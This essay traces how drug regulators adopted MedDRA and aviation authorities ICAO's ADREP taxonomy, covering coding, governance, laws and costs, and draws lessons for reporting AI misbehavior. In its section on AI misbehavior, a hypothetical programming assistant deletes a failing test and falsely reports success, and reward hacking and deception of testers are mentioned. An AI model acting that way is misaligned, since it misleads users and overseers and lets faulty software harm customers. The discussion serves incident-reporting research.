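# How drug safety and aviation adopted common reporting vocabularies, and what this offers for reports of AI misbehavior

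## What a shared safety vocabulary does

Drug regulators and aviation authorities both collect large numbers of reports about harm and near-harm, and both translate those reports into terms from a fixed list. Drug regulators use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA) to record the side effects of medicines. Aviation authorities record aircraft accidents and incidents using the taxonomy of ADREP, the Accident/Incident Data Reporting system of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Each list is the international standard in its field. Reports of unwanted behavior by AI systems have no vocabulary of comparable standing, so it is useful to know how the two older lists became standards.

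A vocabulary here is a fixed, versioned list of defined terms from which the person coding a report must choose. Coding means translating the reporter's own words into those terms. People in aviation tend to call the list a "taxonomy", while drug regulators tend to call it a "terminology".

### Why free text is hard to count

Suppose four reports about one drug reach a regulator. One patient writes that she felt queasy, another that his stomach turned, a nurse notes "nauseous after second dose", and a doctor writes "nausea". A computer search for "nausea" finds only the doctor's report. Better search terms help, but someone has to think of them all beforehand, in every language and with every likely misspelling. The University of Alberta's *Coding Adverse Events with MedDRA*, a help page for researchers, explains that coding is needed because doctors, nurses and study participants each use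 their own words, which analysts then struggle to work with.

Without a shared vocabulary, comparisons are even less reliable than counts. To learn whether a new drug causes more nausea than an old one, an analyst has to count both sets of reports by the same rule. If mostly doctors reported on the old drug and mostly patients on the new one, a difference in wording can look like a difference between the drugs, or hide a real one.

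The same argument appears in aviation. Krastins (2010), in *ECCAIRS Coding Guide*, written for the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), points out that authorities, airlines, aerodromes, air traffic services and maintenance firms all enter data, and that without common rules each record depends heavily on who typed it in. He sets two aims. One is "same term – same meaning". The other is that two occurrences of the same category should have the same fields filled in. (An occurrence, in aviation reporting, is an accident or an incident.)

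Coding loses information. When "Queasy on waking, fine by noon" is coded as Nausea, the code omits the timing. Aviation databases therefore keep the narrative next to the codes. Krastins offers a practical test of the coding, which is that someone who reads the coded events should come to the same understanding as someone who reads the narrative.

### "Queasy" in three drug vocabularies

MedDRA has five levels. *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021) describes the lowest level terms as synonyms and variants of wording, each tied to a single preferred term, which stands for one medical concept. Preferred terms are grouped into high level terms, then high level group terms, then system organ classes, which are organized by part of the body, cause or purpose. Version 28.1, of September 2025, had 90,471 lowest level terms, 27,163 preferred terms and 27 system organ classes. A preferred term may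 belong to more than one class, so an analyst can examine the same data in different ways.

Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?* uses the complaint "queasy" as an example. The coder chooses Feeling queasy, the lowest level term nearest to the patient's word. The coder has no other choice to make, because MedDRA already links that term upward to the preferred term Nausea, then to Nausea and vomiting symptoms, then to Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms, and at the top to Gastrointestinal disorders. EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, has a similar rule for companies coding the conditions that a drug treats. They should choose the one term that best matches the original text rather than every term that might apply, though they may add a second if needed.

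Twenty-five or thirty years ago, the terms for the same report would have come from a different list, and which list depended on where the report was sent. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had built COSTART, the Coding Symbols for a Thesaurus of Adverse Reaction Terms, for reports on drugs already on the market. The World Health Organization had WHO-ART, its Adverse Reaction Terminology, which a centre in Uppsala, Sweden, maintained. MedDRA has since replaced both.

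| Vocabulary | Term for "queasy" | Broadest heading above it |
|---|---|---|
| COSTART | Nausea | Digestive system |
| WHO-ART | Nausea | Gastro-intestinal system disorders |
| MedDRA | Feeling queasy, under Nausea | Gastrointestinal disorders |

Different vocabularies cause little trouble for a complaint as common as nausea. The term is easy to match across lists, and *The medical dictionary for regulatory activities (MedDRA)* (1999) records that MedDRA took terms from both older lists. The headings are harder to match. COSTART put hepatitis under the digestive system, while MedDRA has a separate class for liver and bile duct disorders. A table of "digestive" side effects from a 1990s American database and a table of gastrointestinal side effects from a MedDRA database therefore count different things, even if the patients were identical.

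Differences in the level of detail are another problem. WHO-ART had 2,085 preferred terms, and MedDRA has about thirteen times as many. Recoding reports from the finer list to the coarser one merges cases that a doctor had kept apart. To recode in the other direction, the coder has to return to the original words, if anyone kept them, or guess. The problem can arise even within a single drug's file. Of nine placebo-controlled trials of the antidepressant duloxetine submitted to the EMA for marketing approval, six used COSTART and three used MedDRA.

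The lack of a shared vocabulary probably hurts the detection of rare events most. If four databases each hold three reports of an odd reaction, the reports may look like chance in each, but twelve reports under one term are harder to overlook. The European Union (2003) argued similarly in a directive on aviation reporting that isolated national systems are less efficient than a coordinated network whose members exchange information and so spot safety problems earlier.

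### A runway accident in ADREP terms

ADREP is structured differently from MedDRA because an accident is a sequence of events, whereas a symptom such as nausea is a single finding. ICAO describes the taxonomy as a compilation of attributes (questions) and their values (permitted answers). ICAO's *ECCAIRS 2 Workshop* (2026) lists the main attributes. An occurrence class gives the severity (accident, serious incident or incident), and one or more of 37 occurrence categories give the type. The next levels are event types, descriptive factors and explanatory factors, which *A Human Factors Approach for the Analysis and the Encoding of Aviation* (Pouliquen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2005) matches to the questions what, how and why. The version used in that paper had 493 events, 1,550 descriptive factors and 552 explanatory factors.

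Krastins warns that a bare description of an accident can leave its cause unclear. If an aircraft has just landed and is on the grass beside the runway with broken landing gear, the gear may have broken and sent the aircraft off the runway, or the rough ground may have broken the gear.

The coder first chooses the class, which is accident if the damage is major, and then the category, runway excursion. The *ECCAIRS Coding guidelines* (2024) from ULC, the Polish civil aviation authority, list separate event codes for leaving the runway to the side (2070100) and running off its end (2070400). For an aircraft that left to the side, the coder picks 2070100 and attaches the flight phase, landing.

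The coder then puts the events in order. If investigators established that the gear failed first, the coder enters a landing gear event before the excursion and adds a second category, for failure of a system or component other than the engine. If the excursion came first, the coder reverses the order and leaves out the second category. If nobody knows which came first, the coder may not guess, because Krastins allows only facts that someone has reported or established, or that follow from them. Both he and ICAO provide an event called "Unknown", which the coder places before a consequence whose cause is unknown.

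Descriptive factors add detail, such as the part of the gear that failed. Explanatory factors cover causes, mostly human ones such as pilot fatigue. The category also has its own checklist of fields, including crosswind, braking action, surface contamination, and runway length and width.

All this is laborious, but it lets an analyst years later find every landing in which a gear failure preceded a runway excursion and exclude those in which the excursion broke the gear. The analyst couldn't tell the two apart if both were described as "left runway, gear broken."

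Coders still disagree when they share a vocabulary. Pouliquen and colleagues, from the French accident investigation bureau and a Paris university laboratory, had three pairs, each with an investigator and a human factors specialist, code the same ten light-aircraft reports. The pairs agreed less on explanatory factors than on events or descriptive factors. They generally chose the same term when a cause, such as fatigue, was explicit in the report, but had to interpret the report when the cause was only implied. Some disagreement also arose because investigators did not always look up the definition of the term they picked. Ten short reports are thin evidence for how much lower agreement is on explanatory factors, but the direction of the difference is plausible.

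In a somewhat larger test, reported in *The Utility of Different Data Standards to Document Adverse Drug Event Symptoms*, two pharmacy research assistants independently coded 573 adverse drug events in four standards. Their codes matched most often when they used MedDRA.

Coding takes skill, and often someone other than the reporter does it. Furuta, Okano and colleagues note that the ADREP taxonomy was for trained analysts rather than pilots. According to the TGA's *Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA)*, Australia's drug regulator assigns MedDRA terms itself before a report enters its database.

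### Duty, format and vocabulary

Discussions of incident reporting often conflate reporting duties, formats and vocabularies, which can exist separately. A reporting duty specifies who must report which events. A format specifies the fields in a report, and a vocabulary supplies the permitted answers for some of those fields. In slides introducing occurrence reporting, EASA (2024) separates the duty from the vocabulary, placing who should report and what under the regulations and the ADREP taxonomy among the tools.

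A reporting format specifies which fields a report contains, but not every field needs a shared vocabulary. In ICAO's *Entities and Attributes* (2013), a coder who records slush on a runway types in the depth of the deposit but chooses the extent of the contamination from a predefined list. Both fields belong to the format, but only the second uses a vocabulary. The Network of Analysts' *ECCAIRS Coding Guidance* (2022) includes the headline, file number and date among the fields that European law makes mandatory, and an authority can complete all three without a taxonomy.

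Drug reports also keep the vocabulary separate from the rest of the report. According to Sharma, MedDRA leaves out the patient's age and sex, the name of the drug, and the severity and frequency of the reaction, so the case report (the record of one suspected side effect in one patient) has to hold such details in other fields. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, accordingly catalogues MedDRA as a separate code system, with its own versions and copyright, that messages can use.

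A reporting duty, a format and a vocabulary can each exist without the other two. An online form with a box marked "describe what happened" is a format with neither a duty nor a vocabulary. Drug companies had to report side effects long before regulators shared a list of terms. A vocabulary can also spread where no law requires it. Qureshi (2016) presented MedDRA to a tobacco research conference, and cosmetics makers have begun to use it. The distinction matters for AI because a law may require a company to report a serious incident, as the law defines one, but let the company describe it in any words it likes. Nobody could count the resulting reports by type without coding them first.

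### Two organizations and four levers

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), called the International Conference on Harmonisation until 2015, is the forum where drug regulators and industry associations agree on technical requirements for medicines. It owns MedDRA. ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets standards under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, maintains the ADREP taxonomy.

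Four things besides their quality led people to use the two lists. One was agreement in an international body, which gave regulators and industry a single list to adopt instead of several. ICH, for example, had settled the structure and content of MedDRA version 2.0 by early 1999. Another was a legal duty to code reports in the vocabulary, which goes further than a duty to report.

A maintenance organization adds terms, corrects them and issues new versions. For MedDRA this is a contractor, the Maintenance and Support Services Organization (MSSO), which works under ICH's oversight. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007) explains that a new version appears every half year, and that companies and authorities have to switch on a coordinated date or their systems can't interpret each other's data. Aviation's list needs the same upkeep. Bird strikes have happened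 since the beginning of aviation, but ICAO's revision history shows that birds became an occurrence category only in October 2008.

The remaining way to get people to use a shared vocabulary is shared software. When a program has the terms built in, users code a report by choosing from a menu and may never open the taxonomy itself. In aviation this program is ECCAIRS, and ECCAIRS 2's *Introduction* describes the current version as the official platform for occurrence reports across the European Union.

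### AI misbehavior and who sees it

AI misbehavior is conduct by an AI system that its developer or operator did not intend or authorize, whether it is discovered in testing or in use. For example, a user might ask a programming assistant to fix software that fails a test. The assistant deletes the test and reports success, and the faulty software goes live in a web shop.

Four kinds of observer might report this. A developer who finds it while testing its own model may call it "reward hacking", a researchers' term for scoring well without doing the task. An outside evaluator, who tests the model with whatever access the developer grants, may prefer "specification gaming". The user writes that the assistant cheated. The victim, a customer of the shop, writes that her order vanished and doesn't know that an AI system was involved. This is the "queasy" problem again, but here the observers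 also have very different evidence. The developer can read the system's logs, while the customer knows only that her order is missing.

The definition also depends on what people intended. A coder can record "queasy" knowing only what the patient felt, but coding misbehavior requires knowing what the developer or operator wanted the system to do, which users and victims often cannot find out. Many descriptions also attribute a motive, as when an evaluator writes that a model "tried to deceive" its tester. A motive is an explanation of why something happened, and Pouliquen and colleagues found that even trained accident investigators with a list of defined terms agreed least on that question.

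## How ICH and ICAO agreed on common terms

International agreement came early in both histories, but ICH and ICAO reached it differently. ICH took a British draft, gave it to a working group from six organizations in three regions, and approved the result in under three years. ICAO, an organization of states, set up its reporting system in 1976 and later brought in manufacturers and airlines to help define terms. Anyone who wanted to agree on common terms for AI misbehavior would also have to choose whom to invite and what to give them to work from.

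### Two vocabularies in every region

Before MedDRA, most organizations that processed drug data for regulators used two vocabularies, one for illnesses in general and one for side effects. MedDRA MSSO's *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024) lists the usual pairs.

| Region | Illnesses in general | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases | WHO-ART |
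| United States | ICD-9-CM, a clinical modification of ICD-9 | COSTART |
| Japan | MEDIS, a Japanese version | J-ART, a Japanese version |

Companies often coded safety data from clinical trials in an illness vocabulary and reports on marketed drugs in a side-effect vocabulary. The vocabulary used for a drug's safety data could therefore change when the drug was approved, just when the company and its regulator wanted to know whether ordinary patients were having the reactions seen in trials.

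Multinational companies had the further problem of working with several vocabularies at once. A company with subsidiaries in Germany, the United States and Japan might have to code similar reactions in WHO-ART, COSTART and J-ART to report them to all three regulators, then convert everything into one list to follow the drug worldwide. Conversion took time, and MedDRA MSSO notes that it could also lose or distort data. Contract firms that ran trials for several companies had the same problem when working with each client.

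Many organizations altered the standard lists to suit themselves, and those with enough money wrote their own. The German company Hoechst, for example, had the Hoechst Adverse Reaction Terminology System (HARTS). A private list could meet a company's internal needs, but it was one more vocabulary that somebody would eventually have to reconcile with the others. So by the early 1990s, companies had at least as much reason as regulators to want a single list.

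MedDRA MSSO also says that the older lists themselves lacked specific terms for data entry, had too few levels or only one route for retrieving data, and handled syndromes badly. MSSO maintains MedDRA, so it is not a neutral judge of the lists that MedDRA replaced, but the small size of WHO-ART supports its complaint about specificity.

### The British draft

The United Kingdom's drug regulator, then the Medicines Control Agency (MCA), had its own medical terminology. A European working party of regulators and companies improved it and produced MEDDRA version 1.0. The name then stood for Medical Dictionary for Drug Regulatory Affairs, and the capitals distinguish this draft from the later standard.

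Susan Wood directed the MCA's Post-Licensing Division, which dealt with medicines after approval, and then chaired the ICH working group that turned the draft into an international standard. Colleagues later wrote that she was largely responsible for both conceiving MedDRA and completing it. She died suddenly in September 1998, six months before the first release.

The chair of the group that judged the draft thus came from the British agency that had supplied it. This probably helped with continuity, though it could have raised doubts about the group's fairness. But the FDA checked the draft's quality for itself. It put MEDDRA through an alpha test, an early trial of an unfinished product, and the results appeared in a drug information journal in 1995. Despite any faults the test found, the FDA replaced COSTART, its own list, with the new one two years later.

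### From draft to standard, 1994 to 1999

ICH was still young when it took up the question. According to BfArM's *ICH*, a page from the German drug regulator, the founders in 1990 were the FDA, the European Commission, the Japanese health ministry and the industry associations of the same three regions. EFPIA, the European industry federation, hosted the first meeting, in Brussels, according to its *ICH* (2020).

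By 1994 ICH was working on technical requirements for safety, quality and efficacy. In October of that year its Steering Committee added a set of multidisciplinary topics. M1 was a medical terminology for regulatory purposes, and M2 was a set of electronic standards for transferring regulatory information. Regulators and companies hoped that computers would speed up the exchange of data, and they needed both M1 and M2 for this, because a computer in London can use a case report from Tokyo only if both ends use the same terms and the same structure.

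When ICH began work on a list of names for side effects in October 1994, it had just defined basic terms such as "adverse event" and "adverse drug reaction" in a guideline on the rapid reporting of side effects. According to FDA notices, the agency published a draft of the guideline in July 1993 and gave the public a month to comment. The experts then revised the draft and submitted it to the Steering Committee, and the three regulators endorsed it at the October 1994 meeting.

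The M1 working group included representatives of the six founding organizations and an observer from the World Health Organization (WHO). The European Union acted as rapporteur, the party that leads the drafting and reports on progress. The group set out to produce a terminology with agreed content and structure, and an agreed framework for maintaining it. The group used MEDDRA version 1.0 as its basis.

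At ICH's third conference, in Yokohama in November 1995, Louise Wood gave the rapporteur's progress report, and other speakers presented the European, Japanese and WHO views of the project. WHO's position was awkward because many countries already used WHO-ART, and a successful M1 would displace it.

The draft went through several numbered versions, up to 1.5, while researchers tried it on the kinds of material ICH intended it for. In 1996, one team tested how well it could represent the contents of product data sheets. In 1997, another compared it with an older terminology by coding and analyzing safety data from clinical trials. A 1998 assessment examined its likely effect on adverse event reports and product labels. ICH had already approved the list by then, so this assessment was more useful to people preparing to adopt it than to the working group.

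The fourth ICH conference, which The Pharma Letter's *ICH steering committee expert groups meet* had announced for 16 to 18 July 1997 in Brussels, approved version 2.0 as the "implementable version". It also changed the name from MEDDRA to MedDRA, dropping "Drug" and replacing "Affairs" with "Activities". On 17 July the three regulators also endorsed a standard set of data elements for individual case reports (FDA, 1998). Companies thus got an agreed format and vocabulary at the same conference, in separate documents that ICH could revise independently.

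The FDA says it switched to MedDRA in November 1997, before the public release, replacing both COSTART and the database that used it. Other users had to wait for a maintainer, which ICH chose by open tender. *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025) dates MSSO's first release, version 2.1, to March 1999. Approval came 33 months after M1 began, and the release followed 20 months later.

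### Why a working draft made agreement easier

A committee that starts without a draft has to settle principles first, such as whether to group reactions by organ or by cause, how specific the terms should be, and whether a laboratory result counts as a side effect. A regulator, a trial statistician and a company's safety department will each interpret these principles differently, and none of them can tell what problems a principle will cause until somebody has written the terms. If the committee starts with a draft, the same people can look up "queasy", see where it is classified, and say whether that is acceptable. They may still disagree about particular entries, but most entries are uncontroversial.

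People can also test a draft. The FDA could try MEDDRA years before ICH approved anything, and its staff could judge the list from their experience using it.

The working group also made agreement easier by absorbing terms from the older lists. Version 2.1 included codes from COSTART, WHO-ART, ICD-9, ICD-9-CM, J-ART and Hoechst's private HARTS. Each code appeared in a field beside the MedDRA term that matched or nearly matched the old one. The WHO-ART codes came from a late 1998 edition, so work on linking the lists continued after version 2.0 was approved.

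The codes were meant to help organizations switch to MedDRA. For an old report coded NAUSEA in COSTART, a company's staff could find the MedDRA entry with that code, which is the preferred term Nausea, and put the new term into the record. A program could do much of this for thousands of reports without anyone rereading the originals, which made it easier to agree to a new list. Once most organizations had converted their data, the codes were no longer useful, and MSSO removed them in version 15.0.

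MedDRA's lowest level made absorption easier still because it could keep different organizations' words for the same condition. A list with a single term per condition would have forced one organization to give up its word. The negotiators still had to agree on a preferred term, but people entering data could keep using familiar expressions.

MedDRA's developers took in the old terms but arranged them in a new hierarchy, so a term could end up under a different preferred term from the one it had in its original list. MedDRA MSSO states explicitly that they did not build a metathesaurus, a reference work that links several vocabularies and leaves each one's arrangement intact. If ICH had preserved every region's headings, agreement would have been even easier but much less useful, because the counts in American and European tables of side effects would still have measured different things.

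The draft explains some of the success, but perhaps less than the story suggests. WHO-ART was also a working list, with years of use and a UN agency behind it, yet ICH did not build on it. There were also few parties, and the existing confusion was a daily expense for the companies among them. It is impossible to separate these causes with a single case. A group that spends its time correcting a draft's entries is also less likely to ask whether the whole arrangement is right. Still, it is hard to see how six organizations could have written thousands of medical terms from nothing in 33 months.

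### How ICAO arrived at ADREP

Medicine had many databases that needed a shared list of terms, while aviation started with one central database that needed a list. SKYbrary, an online encyclopedia of aviation safety, dates the ADREP system to 1976 in its entry *ICAO ADREP*. States send ICAO information on accidents and on incidents that matter for safety, and ICAO stores it for states to use. The pooled data would have been of little use without a common taxonomy.

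ICAO uses the abbreviation AIG for both a permanent office and an occasional meeting. The office, the Accident Investigation Section, is responsible for maintaining the ADREP taxonomy. ICAO's *Accident Investigation Section (AIG)* explains that the office also develops and updates the standards in Annex 13, the part of the Chicago Convention's rules that deals with accident investigation. The AIG Divisional Meeting brings together investigation and prevention experts from around the world, mainly to propose amendments to the annex.

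These meetings are rare. *Common European Papers in view of ICAO's Accident Investigation and Prevention (AIG)* (2008), a note from the Council of the European Union, mentions one in 1999 and the next in October 2008. The European states prepared common papers for the 2008 meeting. An expert who wanted to raise a point there would normally have had to convince a national delegation, and perhaps several neighboring ones, before the meeting began.

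The 2008 meeting shows that such a body can usefully make decisions about reporting without debating individual terms. According to ICAO's *Report on Agenda Item 4* (2008), the meeting recommended changes to the annex's chapter on ADREP reporting. The proposed text noted that one accident may require two reports, a preliminary report and a later data report, and referred readers to ICAO's website for guidance on preparing them. The meeting also agreed that states which publish safety data should clearly describe what data they had sampled. The annex provides for the reports, and ICAO can keep the detailed guidance elsewhere and revise it without a world meeting.

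The ADREP taxonomy changed along with computers and the industry, which led to the ADREP 2000 version, according to SKYbrary. The scheme of events and factors that Pouliquen and colleagues tested belongs to the same period. ICAO also had groups that regularly worked with the terms. ICAO's *Occurrence Validation Study Group (OVSG)* describes one that dates from 2001, under an earlier name, and reviews occurrences using the ADREP taxonomy. People who code real accidents together tend to find unclear definitions quickly.

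### The joint team with industry

Investigators and civil servants know how to describe an accident for an official report, but they may know less about how an engine maker distinguishes types of failure, or about the words an airline's safety department uses every day.

ICAO developed common terms through a joint team with the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of government and industry in the United States. The CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT), which has a co-chair from each organization, develops common taxonomies and definitions for accident and incident reporting systems. It brought manufacturers and airlines into a process that states had previously run. The occurrence categories, such as runway excursion, are its best-known product.

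The plural "systems" in that task matters because a definition used only by ICAO would help only with reports from states to ICAO. If airlines and manufacturers also use the definition in their own databases, they can compare their figures with the official ones, and a report may need less translation on its way to the authority.

### A small club and a treaty organization

ICH went from a new topic to an approved vocabulary in less than a third of the time between ICAO's 1999 and 2008 meetings. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ICAO, because a divisional meeting deals with an annex to a treaty, while the AIG section and CICTT can work on terms between meetings. But ICH was quicker mainly because its six organizations could meet several times a year, whereas ICAO must give more than 190 member states the chance to comment on definitions, even when most of them have no strong view.

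ICH had the advantage of technical expertise from the start, because its industry members employed people who coded side effects for a living. ICAO had to add that kind of knowledge through CICTT. In both fields, the people with the most detailed knowledge also had something to lose from the reports. A drug company might prefer a milder word for a reaction, and an aircraft maker would rather have an accident classified as pilot error than as component failure.

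ICH's protection against this was that regulators held half the founding seats, but the separation from industry was incomplete. FDA noted in 1997 that the international drug industry federation, IFPMA, provided ICH's secretariat. NLM, the United States National Library of Medicine, lists IFPMA as MedDRA's owner, acting as trustee for the Steering Committee. An industry body therefore held legal title to the terms regulators used to record harm from that industry's products. This may be partly because ICH did not become a legal entity until October 2015, according to IFPMA's *The International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*. Aviation may have a natural check that medicine lacks. An airline and a manufacturer often have opposite interests in how a report describes the cause of an accident, so each has a reason to object if the other proposes a convenient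 definition. Drug companies compete with one another, but their interests in how side effects are worded are mostly the same.

ICAO had a stronger claim than ICH to represent the world. Nearly every state belongs to ICAO by treaty, including states with no aircraft industry and few airlines. ICH represented Europe, Japan and the United States, which BfArM describes as the three large pharmaceutical markets. Its authority came from the size of those markets and from their regulators' decisions to use MedDRA. O'Hare and colleagues, who work for MSSO, say MedDRA became an international standard because the European, Japanese and American authorities adopted it.

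Both arrangements left people out. Canada, the European Free Trade Area and WHO sat on ICH's Steering Committee only as observers. Most of the world's drug regulators had no seat, and neither did patients or the doctors and nurses whose words the coders would translate. Outsiders could comment when the FDA published a draft guideline, but they could not review a dictionary of thousands of terms in a month. Airlines and manufacturers had no vote in ICAO, an organization of states, and CICTT gave them a role in drafting without changing that. ICAO's partner in CICTT was an American program for commercial aviation, so small operators, private pilots and airlines in poorer countries had less say than large companies.

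Over time the two bodies became more alike. ICAO started with broad membership and later added industry expertise, while ICH started with that expertise and broadened its membership once its standards were in use. By January 2021, ICH included 43 regulatory parties and regional harmonization initiatives alongside the industry associations, according to *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels*. The vocabulary was already more than twenty years old when the newcomers joined, so they could request new terms but had no part in the debate over its structure. WHO had attended that debate only as an observer, and its drug monitoring program now uses MedDRA, as *Mapping the landscape of global programmes to evaluate health interventions in pregnancy* notes.

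## Rules that made MedDRA coding compulsory

ICH approved MedDRA in 1997, but an ICH agreement binds companies only when regulators act on it, and the founding regulators acted differently. The FDA moved its own database to MedDRA within months. In 2003 it proposed requiring companies to code in MedDRA too, but it seems never to have completed that rule. The European Union required MedDRA in a binding regulation in 2012, and Japan requires it in electronic case reports. American companies code in MedDRA today much as European ones do, so legal duties can't fully explain why companies use it.

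### Article 25 in the European Union

The European duty comes from Article 25 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012), which sets rules for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects. Member states, the EMA and every company with a marketing authorization (a licence to sell a medicine) must use MedDRA to classify, retrieve, present, assess and communicate safety information, and to exchange it electronically. The duty extends well beyond incoming reports, so a company that coded each report in MedDRA but grouped the results under its own headings in a safety review would probably be in breach.

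Article 25 requires authorities and companies to ask ICH to add any term they need that MedDRA lacks, and to tell the EMA that they have asked. Companies used to fill such gaps with private terms, but a term that ICH adds is available to everyone who uses MedDRA.

Member states, companies and the EMA must also monitor how they use the terminology, either systematically or through regular random checks. A valid MedDRA term can still be the wrong one for a report. If a patient reports vomiting blood and the coder enters Nausea, a computer that only checks for valid terms will accept the entry, so someone has to compare the code with the report.

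The next article of the regulation covers formats, requiring ICH's standards for the data elements in a case report and for the electronic message that carries them. European law thus sets the vocabulary and the format separately, as ICH had done in 1997, so the Commission can change one without amending the other.

Article 25 does not specify a version of MedDRA. Most of the other terminologies it lists are International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards, and for each of those it gives the year of the edition, such as 2012. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) replaced four outdated editions with ones from 2017, 2018 and 2023. It changed the MedDRA entry only to correct ICH's name, from "Conference" to "Council". The revised article has applied since 12 February 2026.

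If the 2012 regulation had fixed a version of MedDRA in the same way, companies would have been legally tied to an old list for more than a decade while MSSO issued a new one every six months. But by leaving the version open, lawmakers accepted thousands of terms before they were written, and let an organization in which the drug industry has seats write them. The European Union, which helped found ICH, can accept this more easily than a country that has no part in ICH's decisions.

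The regulation also came after European companies had started using MedDRA. By 2007, five years before Article 25, the Danish Medicines Agency was explaining to companies why they and the authorities had to change MedDRA versions on the same date. That guidance would have been pointless unless both sides were already exchanging data in MedDRA. Something earlier must therefore have led companies to adopt the vocabulary, and Article 25 then made its use a uniform duty.

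### The FDA switches its own database

In November 1997 the FDA replaced its Spontaneous Reporting System, which used COSTART, with the Adverse Event Reporting System, which used MedDRA. The agency's own staff now had to use MedDRA, but drug companies didn't, because their reports arrived on paper. The FDA (2014) later wrote that it had received postmarketing reports (those on drugs already on sale) on paper for nearly 35 years, and that it had to convert them into electronic form before entering them in the database. Since the FDA had to process the reports anyway, a company could keep its old vocabulary and leave the translation to the agency.

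Two years after the switch, drug companies reported that they still used the old lists, COSTART or WHO-ART, and added medical terms of their own. FDA's *Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2003) describes the interviews, held in the autumn of 1999. FDA staff and a contractor, Eastern Research Group, visited three companies and telephoned several others, along with some industry consultants.

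The FDA's choice of database may still have had some influence. MedDRA had been publicly available only since March 1999, and a large company could hardly have retrained its coders and rebuilt its systems in half a year. Some of the companies also planned to convert nearly all their old safety data to MedDRA, which the FDA did not intend to require.

They soon had another reason to convert. On 30 October 2000 the FDA told a workshop on MedDRA that a forthcoming proposal would require the vocabulary in postmarketing reports, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA Proposed Rule Will Require MedDRA for Postmarketing AE Reporting* (2000). This gave companies more than two years' notice of the proposal.

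### What the FDA proposed in 2003

The FDA's proposal, published in March 2003, would have required companies to enter a MedDRA preferred term for each suspected reaction in a case report on a marketed drug. For the patient who felt queasy, the company would have entered Nausea, one level above the patient's own expression. The FDA argued that each preferred term represents a single, internationally accepted medical concept, so less meaning is lost when a report is translated or the reporter's wording is colloquial.

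The company would have used the version of MedDRA that was current when it learned of the case. This is sensible for a list that keeps changing, because nobody would have had to recode reports already on file when a new version came out.

Medication errors needed a special rule. If a pharmacist dispensed ten times the intended dose and the patient became nauseous, the company would have coded both the error and the nausea. If a nurse noticed the wrong dose in time, the company would have coded only the error. The vocabulary, though meant for side effects, therefore also needed terms for errors that caused none.

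The FDA considered letting companies choose their own vocabulary but rejected the idea because the use of several medical dictionaries was already causing what it called "major problems" in comparing safety data across the world. A small company could still ask for a waiver if MedDRA was too expensive, and so could a large company with, for instance, a single product that generated only a few reports a year. The agency said it intended to grant all reasonable requests.

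The FDA would probably have lost little data through the waivers. It expected the rule to affect roughly 300 drug and biologics firms, about 190 of them small, but small firms had sent only about 2 percent of the urgent reports (those due within 15 days) in 1998. The risk was to data on individual drugs, because a start-up with one new medicine may hold nearly all the reports on it. If that start-up has a waiver, somebody at the FDA has to code those reports.

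### What the switch was expected to cost

Eastern Research Group used the interviews to estimate what MedDRA would cost the industry. The FDA published these totals:

| Item | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Training | 46.0 |
| Converting old safety data | 31.9 |
| Software that codes automatically | 20.5 |
| Planning and coordination | 16.3 |
| Rewriting internal procedures | 14.8 |
| Changes to computer systems | 14.7 |
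| **All one-time costs** | **144.2** |
| Keeping older vocabularies in use | 15.0 a year |
| Installing new versions | 6.9 a year |
| MedDRA subscriptions | 6.6 a year |
| **All recurring costs** | **28.5 a year** |

Adopting MedDRA would have cost about $172.8 million in the first year. Subscriptions made up only 4 percent of that, so a free vocabulary would have cost nearly as much to adopt. Most of the money would have been spent on staff and old records. A very large drug manufacturer might have spent $330,300 on training alone, and its coders would have needed several months of practice to become proficient.

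The estimate for converting old records works out to about $1.10 per term, or $16,500 for a very small drug firm with 15,000 terms and $275,000 for a very large one with 250,000. It assumes that three quarters of companies would convert at least some of their data. The estimate would have been higher without the conversion codes that MedDRA's developers put beside the new terms, though the FDA did not say by how much.

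The largest recurring cost was maintaining the vocabularies that MedDRA was supposed to replace. A company might keep using COSTART for a drug near the end of its commercial life, or for a late-stage trial, while coding everything else in MedDRA. A company that adopted MedDRA would therefore have had an extra vocabulary to maintain for some years.

These figures are rough. The interviews covered few companies, and some had trouble separating the cost of MedDRA from the cost of a recent merger, or their American operations from the rest of the business. The interviews were also more than three years old when the proposal came out. Moreover, the estimate is closer to the full cost of adopting MedDRA than to the cost added by requiring it. A company that had already decided to convert, or needed MedDRA for its European reports, would have paid most of that cost without an American rule.

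The estimated cost to small firms looked bearable. With one-time costs spread out, it averaged $66,900 a year for a small drug manufacturer, or 0.15 percent of revenue, and $44,400 a year for a small maker of biological products, or 0.28 percent. The share could be much higher for a start-up with almost no revenue, which is presumably why the FDA also offered waivers.

### How the industry answered

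BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, represented more than 1,000 companies and other organizations. In its October comments, it supported the adoption of MedDRA and wanted the FDA to use it more (BIO, 2003). The proposal listed conditions, including seizure and acute liver failure, that companies would always have had to report quickly. BIO asked for MedDRA terms to define each condition, because reporters often describe some of them vaguely. It suggested that an international body develop and maintain the groups of terms, and that the FDA review them at each new release of MedDRA, preferably with such a body. MedDRA terms would then have determined what companies had to report as well as how they described it.

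BIO objected mainly to other requirements. The FDA wanted companies to treat a reaction as possibly due to a drug unless they could rule the drug out. BIO replied that nobody can completely rule a drug out, and calculated that safety reports from trials of unapproved drugs would increase 10- to 12-fold. It also complained that American additions to the international format for periodic reports would defeat the purpose of having one.

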